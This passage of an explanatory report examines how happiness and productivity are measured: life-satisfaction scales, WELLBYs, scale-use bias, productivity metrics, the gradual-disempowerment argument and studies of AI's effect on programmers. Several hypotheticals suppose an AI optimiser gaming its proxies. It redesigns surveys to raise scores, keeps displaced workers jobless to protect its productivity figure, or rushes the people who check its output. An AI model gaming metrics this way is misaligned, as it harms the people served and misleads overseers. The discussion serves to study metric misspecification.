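| Moving home | 0.091 / 0.089 | 0.177 / 0.173 | 0.195 / 0.220 |
| Separating from a partner | 0.154 / 0.151 | 0.192 / 0.180 | 0.193 / 0.191 |
| Changing job | 0.103 / 0.090 | 0.044 / 0.020 | 0.200 / 0.186 |
| Going into hospital | 0.135 / 0.132 | 0.162 / 0.165 | 0.127 / 0.129 |

The satisfaction score did better in nine of the twelve comparisons, though mostly by a small margin. Both models adjusted for age, survey year and stable differences between individuals, so the results in the satisfaction column are not due to the score alone. The more impressive result is that a single number, given on the spot, could match a whole list of facts about people's lives. The chance of leaving also fell fairly steadily with each extra point of satisfaction, which suggests that people use the scale in an orderly way.

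Kaiser and Oswald tested satisfaction with homes, partners, jobs and health, not with life as a whole. Dissatisfaction with life as a whole has no direct equivalent to quitting a job. Their results support using numerical scales for feelings in general, but support the overall life satisfaction question only indirectly.

The World Wellbeing Movement reports that a one-point rise in average life satisfaction, on a scale from 1 to 7, is associated with a rise of roughly 30 percentage points in the governing party's vote share. National averages rarely move that far. But a government that wants to be re-elected has a reason to want the average to rise, whether or not people's lives improve.

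### Experienced and remembered pain

These measures can each be informative and still disagree. In a 1996 study by Kahneman and the physician Donald Redelmeier, patients rated their pain every minute during a colonoscopy, a bowel examination that was often painful at the time, and afterwards judged the procedure as a whole. Their overall judgements tracked the pain at its worst moment and in the last few minutes. The length of the procedure made almost no difference, although some lasted four minutes and others more than an hour.

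Redelmeier, Joel Katz and Kahneman then ran a trial with 682 patients, published in 2003. For half of them, the doctor left the tip of the instrument in place for up to three extra minutes at the end, which was uncomfortable but less painful than what had come before. These patients had all the pain of the normal procedure plus some more, but they remembered the experience as less unpleasant, at 4.4 on a ten-point scale compared with 4.9 for the others.

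A hospital system that minimised the total of the minute-by-minute pain ratings would remove the instrument as soon as possible, while one that minimised remembered pain would leave it in longer. Bentham's hedonism favours the first system, since the extra minutes only add more pain. There is also a case for the second, because patients who had the longer procedure were somewhat more likely to come back for another examination, which could save their lives.

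These results don't apply directly to life satisfaction, which is more than a memory of past feelings. People may judge their lives by their careers or their children and hardly think about how they felt on a given day. But life satisfaction is still a judgement made looking back, and it can differ from how people felt day to day.

### Income, mood and life evaluation

The best-known disagreement between the measures concerns income. In 2010 Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton found in US Gallup data that, above about $75,000 a year, people with higher incomes reported no better daily feelings but still placed themselves higher on the Cantril ladder. Matthew Killingsworth later used experience sampling by phone and found that feelings also kept improving with income above that level.

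The two sides and the psychologist Barbara Mellers carried out a joint analysis in 2023. *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated* (Arslan, 2024) summarises their finding that happiness rises on average with the logarithm of income, but levels off above $100,000 among the unhappiest 20% of people. A logarithmic relationship means that each doubling of income goes with the same gain in happiness, so a rise from $50,000 to $100,000 goes with the same gain as a rise from $100,000 to $200,000.

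Arslan doubts that $100,000 is the income at which money stops making the unhappiest 15% happier. Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers took that figure from the 2010 study, adjusted for inflation, instead of estimating it from the newer data. They then fitted separate lines below and above it without requiring the lines to meet. In the unhappiest group, happiness jumps at $100,000, which makes little sense if money is supposed to stop helping there. The evidence that happiness generally rises with income looks stronger than the evidence for the exact point at which some people stop benefiting.

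Other instruments show a weaker link between income and happiness. *Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness, but Are Richer People Less Happy* cites analyses of the American Time Use Survey and a German survey that found no relationship between income and happiness in daily life. An AI system that set taxes or wages could therefore choose different policies depending on whether its happiness data came from a ladder, a phone app or a diary. None of these studies shows what would happen if the system gave people more money, because richer people also differ from poorer people in other ways.

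### What a system would do with each measure

Suppose that a city tells an AI system to make its residents happier and lets it set bus timetables, training grants and rents in public housing. What it does depends on which measure stands for happiness:

- Life satisfaction or the Cantril ladder. The system would put a lot of effort into jobs, because unemployment goes with such a large drop in satisfaction. It would accept a miserable two-hour commute if the job at the end of it raised people's view of their lives by more.
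- Yesterday's feelings or experience sampling. Buses would probably come first, since people feel a bad journey every day. Training grants would look poor for as long as the students were tired and worried, and the system might cancel them before the benefits arrived.
- The U-index. The system would look for hours that are slightly unpleasant and push them just above zero. It would gain nothing by making an agonising hour merely unpleasant, so people in severe pain could come last.
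- Purpose. Grants for training and voluntary work would look attractive. An exhausted woman who looks after her disabled brother might get no help, because she already rates what she does as worthwhile.

The measures overlap, and a secure home would probably improve people's scores on all of them, but they classify different people as badly off. According to HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021), only around 1% of people in Britain did badly on all four ONS questions between 2014 and 2016. Far more do badly on at least one, as the figures for anxiety show.

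### The WELLBY

To compare a bus route with a training grant, a government also needs to count how many people benefit and for how long. The British government's unit for this is the WELLBY, short for wellbeing-adjusted life year. One WELLBY is a one-point change in life satisfaction on the 0 to 10 scale, for one person for one year.

The Treasury values a WELLBY at £13,000, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000. According to HACT's *Measuring life satisfaction*, the low value is based on the price the government already puts on a year of life in good health, and the high value comes from research on how much extra income would raise life satisfaction by the same amount. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper reviewing methods and approaches* recommends using £13,000 as the central value for every point, wherever it falls on the scale.

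The figure dates from 2021 and is in 2019 prices, so analysts have to adjust it for inflation before comparing it with today's costs. The Treasury does not appear to have replaced it. When an MP asked in June 2026 whether the guidance would be updated, Chancellor Rachel Reeves pointed to the 2021 document and announced no new version, according to Westminster Brief's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026).

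Suppose a befriending scheme raises the life satisfaction of 500 lonely people by 0.2 points each for three years:

1. 500 people × 0.2 points × 3 years = 300 WELLBYs.
2. 300 WELLBYs × £13,000 = £3.9 million.

The low and high values would give £3 million and £4.8 million. An official appraisal would give somewhat lower totals because it discounts benefits in later years, as HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* sets out. If the scheme costs £2 million, it looks worthwhile on any of these values.

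The same arithmetic turns small measurement errors into large sums. A gain of 0.1 points for a million people is worth £1.3 billion a year, and switching from online forms to telephone interviews might raise scores by that much without changing anyone's life. WELLBYs also leave out daily feelings, except where they affect how people judge their lives. A total of 300 WELLBYs could also come from 60 desperate people who each gain five points for a year. An AI system that maximised WELLBYs would give equal priority to helping them and helping the 500, which would be right only if a point means the same amount of wellbeing for everyone, at every step of the scale.

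## Whether happiness scores can be compared and added

A person's reporting function is the rule by which they turn an inner state into an answer on a scale. Everyone who answers a life satisfaction question uses one, mostly without noticing, and a researcher sees only the number that comes out. Adding 300 one-point gains together makes sense only if people's reporting functions meet three conditions:

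- Equal steps. Going from 2 to 3 has to be as large an improvement as going from 8 to 9.
- Agreement between people. Two people whose lives are going equally well in their own eyes have to give the same number.
- Stability. A person's 7 this year has to mean what their 7 meant ten years ago.

None of these conditions holds exactly. How much that matters depends on what the scores are for, and an AI system that compares policies needs more from them than most researchers do.

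### Unequal steps

In 2019 the economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang argued that a researcher could reverse almost any finding from happiness scales by spacing the steps differently. Suppose everyone in group A answers 5, while half of group B answers 2 and half answers 9. Group B has the higher average, 5.5 against 5.

Now suppose that steps near the bottom of the scale represent larger differences in happiness than steps near the top, so that the true value of each answer is its square root. Group A's average becomes 2.24. Group B's answers become 1.41 and 3, which average 2.21, so group A is now ahead. The answers people gave are the same, and so is their order from least to most happy.

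A milder change than the square root would also reverse the ranking in this example. The groups tie when each step between 2 and 5 is a third wider than each step between 5 and 9, and group A leads if the difference is any larger. The ranking can be reversed because more people in group B answer 6 or higher, but more people in group A answer 3 or higher. If the unhappier half of group B answered 5 instead of 2, group B would have at least as many people as group A at or above every score, and no spacing that kept the answers in order could put group A ahead.

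Comparing medians would avoid the problem, since the person in the middle stays in the middle however wide the steps between scores are. But an AI system told to raise the median could ignore the unhappiest 40% of the population.

A spacing that would reverse a result might not match how anyone uses the scale, so Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, measure how far a spacing departs from equal steps. They divide the standard deviation of the gaps between neighbouring answers by the largest standard deviation those gaps could have. The result, C, is 0 when all the gaps are equal and 1 when a single gap contains the whole scale, as it would if the answers from 0 to 6 all meant one level of happiness and the answers from 7 to 10 all meant a higher one.

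The square root has a C of about 0.25 on a 0 to 10 scale. The smallest change that makes groups A and B tie has a C of only 0.04 by Kaiser and Lepinteur's formula.

### How people space the numbers

In April 2026 Kaiser and Lepinteur asked 1,127 adults in Britain and the United States how satisfied they were with their lives, and then how they had pictured the scale. Participants dragged markers for the numbers along a line until the distances matched what they had in mind. The markers started in random places, with an average C of about 0.3.

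Among the 883 people who passed the attention and comprehension checks, the average C was 0.17. About a third said they wanted the steps to be equal, another third departed from that only slightly, and very few had a C above 0.5.

People may not know how they used a scale a minute earlier. Someone who gets bored also leaves some of the random spacing in place, although Kaiser and Lepinteur adjust for this. Three other methods gave similar results:

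- They told some participants to treat the steps as equal and compared their answers with everyone else's. The difference implied a C of 0.12.
- In a separate British survey, people stated the size of each gap directly, which also gave 0.12.
- People rated their height and weight from 0 to 10 and then gave the real figures. This produced about 0.14 for height and between 0.17 and 0.24 for weight.

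The height and weight test is useful because it doesn't ask people to describe their own thinking, although they might use a scale differently when rating their height than when rating their life. Together, the four methods suggest that a C of up to 0.20 is a reasonable guide to what is plausible in Britain and America. They can't show how people in, say, India or Nigeria space the scale.

### Signs and exchange rates

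Kaiser and Lepinteur then repeated the analyses in 73 papers from leading economics journals. These contained 28,522 coefficients, each an estimate of how satisfaction differs with one factor, such as marriage, when the other factors in the analysis stay the same. A plausible change in the spacing between answers could reverse the sign of about 25% of the coefficients. Allowing any spacing that keeps the answers in order raises the share to about 60%.

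The 25% figure overstates the problem. Four-fifths of the coefficients belong to background variables that the papers did not report, and a typical coefficient in the collection was too small to distinguish from zero. Plausible spacings reversed almost none of the statistically significant results that the papers discussed.

Results that only just reached significance were less robust. About 85% of those with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 lost their significance under a plausible spacing of the scale points. (A p-value is the chance of seeing a result at least that strong if there were no effect.) Other survey measures have the same problem. In the top five economics journals, some spacing could reverse the sign of 41% of the coefficients for wellbeing, 58% of those for trust and 56% of those for attitudes to risk.

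So a government can safely conclude that unemployed people are less satisfied with their lives. It can be much less confident about how much money would make up for losing a job. Kaiser and Lepinteur calculated this amount from Gallup interviews with 1.2 million Americans. If the steps between scores are equal, a person on the median household income of $54,000 would need about $226,000 more each year. If C can be up to 0.20, the amount could be anything from $186,000 to $312,000.

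The range is even wider in the published papers. Nine studies included both unemployment and income, and Kaiser and Lepinteur divided the coefficient for unemployment by the one for the logarithm of income. Ignoring the minus sign, the average ratio ranged from about 2 to about 5 under plausible spacings. Because the income figure is a logarithm, a person's income would have to be about seven times as high to make up for unemployment at a ratio of 2, and about 148 times as high at a ratio of 5.

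These figures are not reliable estimates of what a job is worth in income, since most of the studies compare people who differ in many other ways. But an AI system choosing between a job programme and a tax cut would need an estimate of this kind. Two systems with the same data could choose different policies if they used different but equally defensible spacings between the points on the happiness scale.

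### Where zero lies

We can compare a bus route with a training grant by adding up the improvements in people's happiness scores. Comparing either with an ambulance service, which saves lives, also requires a neutral point, the score at which living another year is neither good nor bad for the person. Kaiser (2026), in *Comments on Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, lists the neutral point among the unsolved problems of wellbeing measurement.

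Suppose an ambulance service would give one person ten more years at a satisfaction of 6, and for the same money a park would raise the satisfaction of 100 people by half a point for a year. The park is worth 50 WELLBYs. If the neutral point is 0, the ambulance service is worth 60, more than the park. If the neutral point is 2, each extra year is worth only 4, so the ambulance service is worth 40, less than the park. The label on 0 is "not at all satisfied", which doesn't establish whether a life at 0 is worth living.

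### When two people use the same scale differently

Even if every step on the scale were equal, one person's 7 could be another person's 5. To detect such differences, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues use calibration questions, designed to have the same true answer for everyone (*Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, 2023). One asks how dark a grey circle is, from 0 to 100, and others ask how curvy a line is. Others describe a situation, such as often forgetting things, and ask people to rate it. If one person gives higher numbers than another for the same circles, the two probably use the scale differently.

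Benjamin and colleagues put 18 of these questions to 3,358 people in the United States, whom they recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. They describe each person by two numbers. The shift is how far someone's answers sit above or below other people's, and the stretch is how widely they spread their answers out. Leaving out random error, the model is:

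answer = 60 + shift + stretch × (common value − 60)

The common value is the average answer the whole population would give for that state. The 60 comes from the data, as the point around which people's scales spread out. The average person has a shift of 0 and a stretch of 1. Here is how two people with no shift would answer:

| Common value | Answer with a stretch of 0.5 | Answer with a stretch of 1.5 |
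|---|---|---|
| 80 | 70 | 90 |
| 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 40 | 50 | 30 |

Of two equally happy people, the one with the larger stretch looks happier when both are doing well and unhappier when both are doing badly. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that 95% of people have a stretch between 0.4 and 1.6, so large differences are common. The standard deviation of the shift is about 8 points. An AI system that sent help to whoever gave the lowest scores would favour people who use the ends of the scale over equally unhappy people who stay near the middle.

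The correction depends on four assumptions, which Kaiser's slides set out:

1. One person's use of the scale is a shifted and stretched version of another's. When Benjamin and colleagues plotted the average answers of different groups against each other, the points lay close to straight lines.
2. Everyone perceives the calibration questions in the same way. Screens differ in brightness, though, and people who read about a situation may fill in the missing details from their own lives.
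3. People use the numbers in the same way for the calibration questions as for their own wellbeing.
4. Random errors in the answers are unrelated to one another and to how people's lives are going.

The second and third assumptions are hard to satisfy together. A grey circle looks much the same to everyone but has little to do with anybody's life. People's average ratings of the visual questions had a correlation of only 0.12 with their average ratings of their own wellbeing, compared with 0.39 for the written situations. The higher correlation could mean that the written questions capture more of how people rate their lives, or that happy people imagined each situation as part of a happy life. Benjamin and colleagues had in fact told participants to assume that everything else in their lives stayed the same.

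They also estimate that only about three-fifths of the variation in how people use scales carries over from one topic to another. A correction based on how people rate circles and lines would miss much of the rest.

The correction barely changed the links between life satisfaction and characteristics such as age and income, but it did change several of the links with anxiety. The variance of wellbeing across the population fell by more than half once Benjamin and colleagues removed random error and differences in scale use. A government that tried to reduce inequality in happiness could therefore spend a lot of effort on differences that exist only in people's answers.

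Comparisons between large groups are safer. The demographic characteristics in the survey explained only 7% of the variation in shift and 14% of the variation in stretch, so most of the variation is between people within the same group and tends to cancel out in averages. The correction works badly for individuals. Even with 18 calibration questions, the typical error in a person's estimated shift was almost half as large as the standard deviation of the estimates, and Benjamin and colleagues advise against correcting individual scores. This is a problem for any AI system meant to tailor its decisions to each person.

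Two economists who work on the same problem, Caspar Kaiser and Alberto Prati, reviewed the paper in 2025. Both praised it highly, according to *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, a summary of the reviews by The Unjournal, which publishes open assessments of research. Kaiser wanted more varied and reliable samples and a comparison with older correction methods. Prati was mainly concerned that large surveys have little room for the extra questions the method needs, and it isn't clear how well it works with two or three of them instead of 18. Benjamin and colleagues are preparing a revised version with data from a large representative American survey.

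### When the scale moves

In 1974 the economist Easterlin challenged the link between growth and better lives. The paradox named after him is that richer people are more satisfied than poorer people at any one time, yet average satisfaction hardly rises over decades as a country gets richer. One explanation, the hedonic treadmill, is that people's expectations rise with their incomes, so they end up no happier. The other, rescaling, is that people do become happier but rate their lives more strictly, because they can now imagine a better life than before.

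Both explanations predict the same flat line. Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, try to learn more by also asking people how satisfied they were in the past. Suppose a woman answered 7 last year and answers 7 again this year, but now remembers last year as a 6. If her memory is right, her life last year rates a 6 on the scale she uses today, so her life has improved and her grading has become stricter.

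Or she may remember last year as worse than it was. Prati and Senik themselves reported in 2022 that people tend to underestimate their past happiness, and much of the case for rescaling depends on how much they underestimate it.

To estimate it, they interviewed 1,647 Americans twice, two weeks apart, on the assumption that nobody's scale changes much in a fortnight. On average, people remembered their earlier position on the Cantril ladder as 0.12 points lower than the answer they had actually given. Prati and Senik subtract this amount, treating it as the same however far back people are looking. For the woman who remembers her 7 as a 6, they offer two versions of the correction:

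- If her whole scale has moved up, her life this year rates 7 + (7 − 6 − 0.12) = 7.88 on last year's scale.
- If the bottom has stayed put and the top has moved further away, it rates 7 × 7 ÷ (6 + 0.12) = 8.01.

They applied both versions to American surveys from 1959 to 2008, when GDP per head almost tripled. In 1959 the average position on the ladder was 6.58, but in 1964 Americans placed their lives five years earlier at only 5.92. Similar gaps recur throughout the period, and the corrections accumulate. By 2008, average happiness had roughly doubled if the whole scale moved, and was about two and a half times its 1959 level if only the top moved. The uncorrected average also rose, to 7.28, but mainly at points where the data switched from one survey series to another.

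If the correction is right, the Easterlin paradox disappears. But the result depends heavily on how accurately people remember. The version in which the whole scale moves subtracts the memory error nine times between 1959 and 2008. If people's error over five years were 0.6 points instead of 0.12, the rise of about six points would shrink by more than four. Prati and Senik tested errors of up to 0.6 and still found an increase, though it must have been much smaller.

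Their evidence that the error stays constant is that when they asked 557 people in Britain to recall their monthly income from one and two years ago, the average error was about the same for both. But people can often work out an old salary from a job title or a payslip, and they have no such record of how satisfied they were. A belief that life keeps getting better could also distort memories of five years ago much more than memories of two weeks ago.

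Prati and Senik's best evidence that the correction isn't just optimism is that it lowers the scores in bad years. In France, average life satisfaction in 2020, the year of the first Covid lockdowns, was among the highest on record, but the corrected figure fell. In Ukraine, the average position on the ladder was the same in 2023, during the Russian invasion, as in 2018, but the corrected figure was almost two points lower. A government that relied on the uncorrected scores would have concluded that the invasion had left Ukrainians no worse off on average. But the two Ukrainian surveys had different respondents, and millions of Ukrainians had left the country by 2023.

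The corrected scores are also more closely related to events in people's lives. In a British survey, events such as a new job or a new baby explained about 3% of the variation in changes in uncorrected life satisfaction scores, compared with 10% or 11% for the corrected scores. In older German data, the birth of a child was associated with lower satisfaction in the uncorrected scores but higher satisfaction in the corrected ones.

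This is weaker support than it seems. In the version where the whole scale moves, the corrected change is today's answer minus the remembered one, less the small allowance for memory. The British participants gave both answers in the interview where they listed the year's events. A new father who believes children bring happiness may give a lower score to the year before his daughter was born, whatever he felt at the time. Easterlin's own explanation was similar. He thought people remember their past circumstances, such as their income, and judge them by today's standards.

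Prati and Senik also asked Americans directly whether their idea of the best possible life had changed in the previous five years. About 42% said it was higher, 38% said it was the same and 20% said it was lower. Many people therefore notice some change, although the question may have influenced their answers by giving the example of somebody whose ideal income had risen from $200,000 to $250,000.

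Prati and Senik don't claim to have ruled out the hedonic treadmill. They call both extremes implausible and expect the truth to lie in between, which seems right. If so, American happiness rose over those fifty years, but nobody can yet say by how much.

The difference between the two explanations matters for an AI system. Suppose the system persuades people to expect less from life, and their scores go up. If the treadmill explanation is right, they really are happier, whatever Sumner would say about how they got there. On the rescaling explanation, they feel the same as before but give those feelings a higher score.

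### Earlier questions and missing answers

The ONS has good reason to ask about wellbeing early in its interviews. In 2012 the economist Angus Deaton reported that Americans placed themselves lower on the ladder when Gallup had first asked them about politics. The drop was larger than in the worst months of the financial crisis. Keeping the same questions in the same order protects comparisons over time, but not comparisons between countries whose surveys begin with different topics. An AI system in charge of the questionnaire could redesign it to move the national average, something a statistical office could also do by accident.

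Missing answers can have effects of a similar size. Suppose nine people in ten have an average satisfaction of 8 and the rest all have a satisfaction of 3, so the true average is 7.5. If everyone in the happier group answers the survey but only half of the less happy group does, the survey average will be 7.74. That error is larger than the fall in British life satisfaction between early 2019 and early 2026.

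Statisticians usually give more weight to groups that reply less often, such as young men. This doesn't remove the bias if unhappy young men reply less often than happy ones. Following the same people over time has a similar weakness, since those who drop out may differ from those who stay. About a third of Prati and Senik's British participants did not return for the second interview a year later.

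If the same kinds of people refuse surveys every year, the error stays roughly constant and the trend can still be informative. But a policy can change who answers. If an AI system lengthened the working day, some exhausted people might stop responding, and average satisfaction among those who still responded could go up.

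## What productivity measures, and what it leaves out

The other half of the instruction is to keep people productive. Productivity seems easier to measure than happiness, because firms already record what they sell and how long their staff work. But the usual measure misses a lot of useful work, and it can rise tenfold while nine in ten workers lose their jobs.

### Labour productivity and total factor productivity

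Economists calculate labour productivity with a simple fraction:

labour productivity = value of output ÷ hours worked

Labour productivity is output divided by hours worked. Statisticians usually measure output as value added, which is a firm's sales minus what it spends on materials and services from other firms. A bakery that turns $400 of flour and electricity into $1,000 of bread in 20 hours of work has a labour productivity of $30 an hour. To compare years, statisticians also remove the effect of inflation.

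Labour productivity rises when the bakers get better ovens, even if they work exactly as before. Total factor productivity (TFP) allows for the ovens too. A common version is:

TFP = Y ÷ (K^α × L^(1−α))

Y is output, K is capital (equipment, buildings and software) and L is hours worked. The weight α is usually about 0.3, roughly the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. If the bakery doubles its capital and sells 23% more bread with the same staff, labour productivity rises by 23% and TFP doesn't change, because the extra ovens account for the whole gain. TFP, which the economist Moses Abramovitz called a "measure of our ignorance", captures any change in output that changes in the inputs don't account for, whether it comes from a better recipe or a mistake in the data.

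Neither figure measures effort or busyness. Somebody digging a ditch with a spade works harder than somebody driving a digger but gets less done per hour. A day of pointless meetings adds eight hours to the bottom of the fraction and nothing to the top. The value of output is what buyers pay for it, which may have little to do with how useful it is, so a designer who finds a way to make gamblers lose money faster on slot machines counts as highly productive.

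### What the statistics miss

Suppose a hospital scanner costs the same as last year's model but finds tumours earlier. Unless statisticians adjust for the improvement, output looks unchanged. They make such adjustments for computers and cars by estimating what buyers pay for each feature. This is much harder to do for a new drug or a better maths lesson.

State schools and the police don't sell their services, so statisticians had no prices to value them by and traditionally used the cost of providing them instead. By that method, a school that taught the same children equally well with less money would appear to produce less. Britain now measures some public services more directly, by counting pupils taught or patients treated, for example, but it still values others, such as defence, at cost.

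GDP leaves out most unpaid care. If a woman who looks after her father takes an office job and pays a carer to replace her, GDP rises by roughly the sum of the two wages, even if her father gets the same care as before. An AI system told to raise GDP would have a reason to push her to take the job whether or not she wanted it.

Free digital services are a newer gap in GDP. GDP includes the advertising that pays for a search engine, but not what the searches are worth to the people who make them. In 2019 the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues proposed a second measure, GDP-B, where B stands for benefits. They estimate the value of a free service by asking people how much money they would accept to go without it, and they make some of the offers real so that people have a reason to answer honestly. In one experiment, the median Facebook user wanted about $48 to give the site up for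 a month. If 100 million people each got $30 of benefit a month from a free service, GDP-B would add $36 billion a year.

GDP-B fills a gap, but it measures how much people want something, so it shares a weakness with desire theories of wellbeing. Someone hooked on an app would demand a lot of money to give it up, like the addict in Parfit's example.

### A thousand workers and a hundred

Suppose 1,000 people each work 40 hours a week and together produce $2 million of goods a week. That is 40,000 hours of work, or $50 an hour. Their employer then buys machines, and 100 people can produce the same goods in 4,000 hours. Labour productivity rises to $500 an hour, but output hasn't changed and 900 people have no work.

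The other 900 could fare very differently without the machines changing at all:

| Arrangement | Weekly output | Hours worked | Labour productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people work 40 hours, before the machines | $2 million | 40,000 | $50 |
| 100 people work 40 hours and 900 have no work | $2 million | 4,000 | $500 |
| All 1,000 people work 4 hours | $2 million | 4,000 | $500 |
| 100 people work with the machines, and 900 find other jobs producing $20 an hour | $2.72 million | 40,000 | $68 |

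An AI system that maximised labour productivity would rank mass unemployment and a four-hour week equally, and both far above the last arrangement, in which everybody has a job and there are more goods to go round. Stopping the 900 from finding work would keep its score high. Something similar happened by accident in 2020, when American output per hour rose during the lockdowns partly because many people in low-paid service jobs had stopped working.

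TFP rises less. If the machines increase the firm's capital tenfold and α stays at 0.3, TFP rises to about 2.5 times its earlier level instead of ten times. But TFP also doesn't measure what happens to the 900. Output per person, counting those without work, is less misleading here because it stays at $2,000 a week after the machines arrive.

Like GDP, though, output per person doesn't show who gets the money. At a wage of $30 an hour, the 1,000 workers used to receive $1.2 million of the $2 million. The remaining 100 receive $120,000, and the $1.08 million no longer paid in wages goes to whoever owns or supplies the machines. After earlier waves of automation, most displaced workers eventually found other jobs, but the firm's productivity doesn't show whether the 900 workers it replaced will too.

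### When production no longer needs people

Over the past two centuries, higher productivity did mostly go with better lives. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this was partly because production needed people. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Firms need workers, so they have to pay them. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so they have a reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content.
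2. Workers spend their wages, which gives firms a reason to make things people want.
3. If AI can do the work more cheaply, firms and governments lose much of their reason to look after people. People also lose the power to stop production by going on strike.
4. Output and productivity could then keep growing while people have less and less influence over what the economy produces and for whom.

This could all happen without a hostile machine or a sudden breakthrough. In the example above, a strike by 900 of the original workers would have stopped most production before the machines arrived, but afterwards the same 900 people could stay home for a year without changing output.

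One objection is that people can have a claim on what an economy produces without working. Pensioners and shareholders already live on output that others make. If citizens owned the machines, or taxed the firms that did, they would still have money to spend, and firms would still compete to please them. Norway pays for much of its public spending with oil and gas money, and its government still serves its citizens.

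But property and pensions depend on a state to enforce them, and a state that gets its revenue from machines needs its citizens' cooperation less. Norway was also a democracy long before it found oil. The objection shows that people could keep their influence if they secured it in time, but that doesn't mean the old link between productivity and welfare would survive without that effort.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they also assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose influence. A long pause in progress would give governments more time to act, but it wouldn't make productivity a better guide to how people are doing in industries where machines had already replaced them.

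### A trial of programmers

An AI system that manages people would also need to measure how productive each of them is. Asking them may not help, judging by a trial from METR, a research group that tests AI systems. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each one.

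The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had saved them 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI. Experts in economics and machine learning were even further off, having predicted savings of 39% and 38% respectively.

The programmers were reasonably good at predicting how long each task would take. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, whether or not they could use AI. They misjudged only the effect of using AI. They knew their projects very well, so the AI could help them less, and they accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, which may be why it felt faster.

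Becker and colleagues timed the work because other measures can mislead. The programmers wrote 47% more lines of code, relative to the expected length of the tasks, when they could use AI. By a rough calculation, that is about a quarter more lines per hour. A manager who counted lines would have seen productivity go up even though the tasks took longer.

The trial used AI tools from early 2025, which are now far out of date. Even then, METR (2025) thought the finding that people misjudge their own speed was much more robust than the finding that AI slows programmers down.

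METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. In February METR (2026) reported that tasks took the original group 18% less time with AI and the new group 4% less. Both results are also consistent with no effect. METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, because the people who benefit most from AI were avoiding the trial. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand.

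As AI becomes more useful, it gets harder to find people who will work without it for comparison. Their absence distorts the comparison in much the same way that unhappy people distort a wellbeing survey's average by skipping it.

Surveys don't require anyone to give up AI, but respondents can still misjudge their speed. In May METR (2026) published a survey in which the typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The typical reported increase in the value of their work was smaller, between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial.

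### Code written and hours saved

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, reported much larger figures in its stock market filing of October 2026. Code contributed per engineer per day in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level, according to the filing, as Montoro (2026) reports in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*. Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. The filing doesn't define a contribution, which could be a single line or a whole set of changes.

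These figures show that the way Anthropic produces software has changed enormously. To get from there to productivity, someone has to work out what the extra code is worth. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried this with an earlier figure, that Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. His simplest model is:

research output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

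Here β is the share of time researchers spent on coding before AI, which Kwa takes to be half. If code increases eightfold and everything else stays the same, research output rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8. Research also depends on computing power, which more code doesn't provide. By one estimate Kwa cites, making researchers 2.8 times as productive would speed up research progress by a factor of only about 1.8.

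The code may also be worth less than before. Kwa's rough guess is that AI takes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same job, which would reduce the eightfold increase to about 4.4-fold. People also now write programs they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand, such as one that charts how a project's tasks depend on each other. After considering these problems, Kwa puts the gain in researcher output at around 2.5 times, though some of his colleagues disagree.

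The same formula would turn 45 times as much code into 6.7 times as much research, but relying on that result would be rash. The 8-fold and 45-fold figures come from neighbouring quarters, and some of the difference between them must reflect their different baselines. Some may also reflect who counts as an engineer or a contributor, and the rest could be real growth.

Anthropic has better evidence of productivity than the volume of code. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. Each salesperson closed more sales, and the company processed more contracts. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, adds that engineers deleted or reversed code from AI agents no more often than code from people, which makes it less likely that the new code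 is mostly bad. But employees didn't adopt the tools at random, so early adopters may have differed from the rest.

Work has also moved to reading, checking and meetings. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their AI agents produce. Checking code has become the slow step at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that the typical employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago.

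The agents spend more time waiting for people than working. Hochstein (2026) points out in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the study never discusses whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business. An AI manager that treated idle agents as waste might rush the people who check their work, which would let mistakes through.

Scientists report a similar shift. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. If a scientist did 40 hours' worth of work in 33, labour productivity would be 21% higher. In practice, the scientists put most of the saved time into more research.

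The seven hours are the scientists' own estimate, and the programmers in METR's first trial got even the direction of the effect wrong. Today's tools are much better, so a real saving is quite plausible, but the survey can't show how large it is or how many more discoveries the time produced. The same scientists reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a strong need to check what AI produces. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in an interview in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that discovery still depends on kinds of work that AI may not yet do well.

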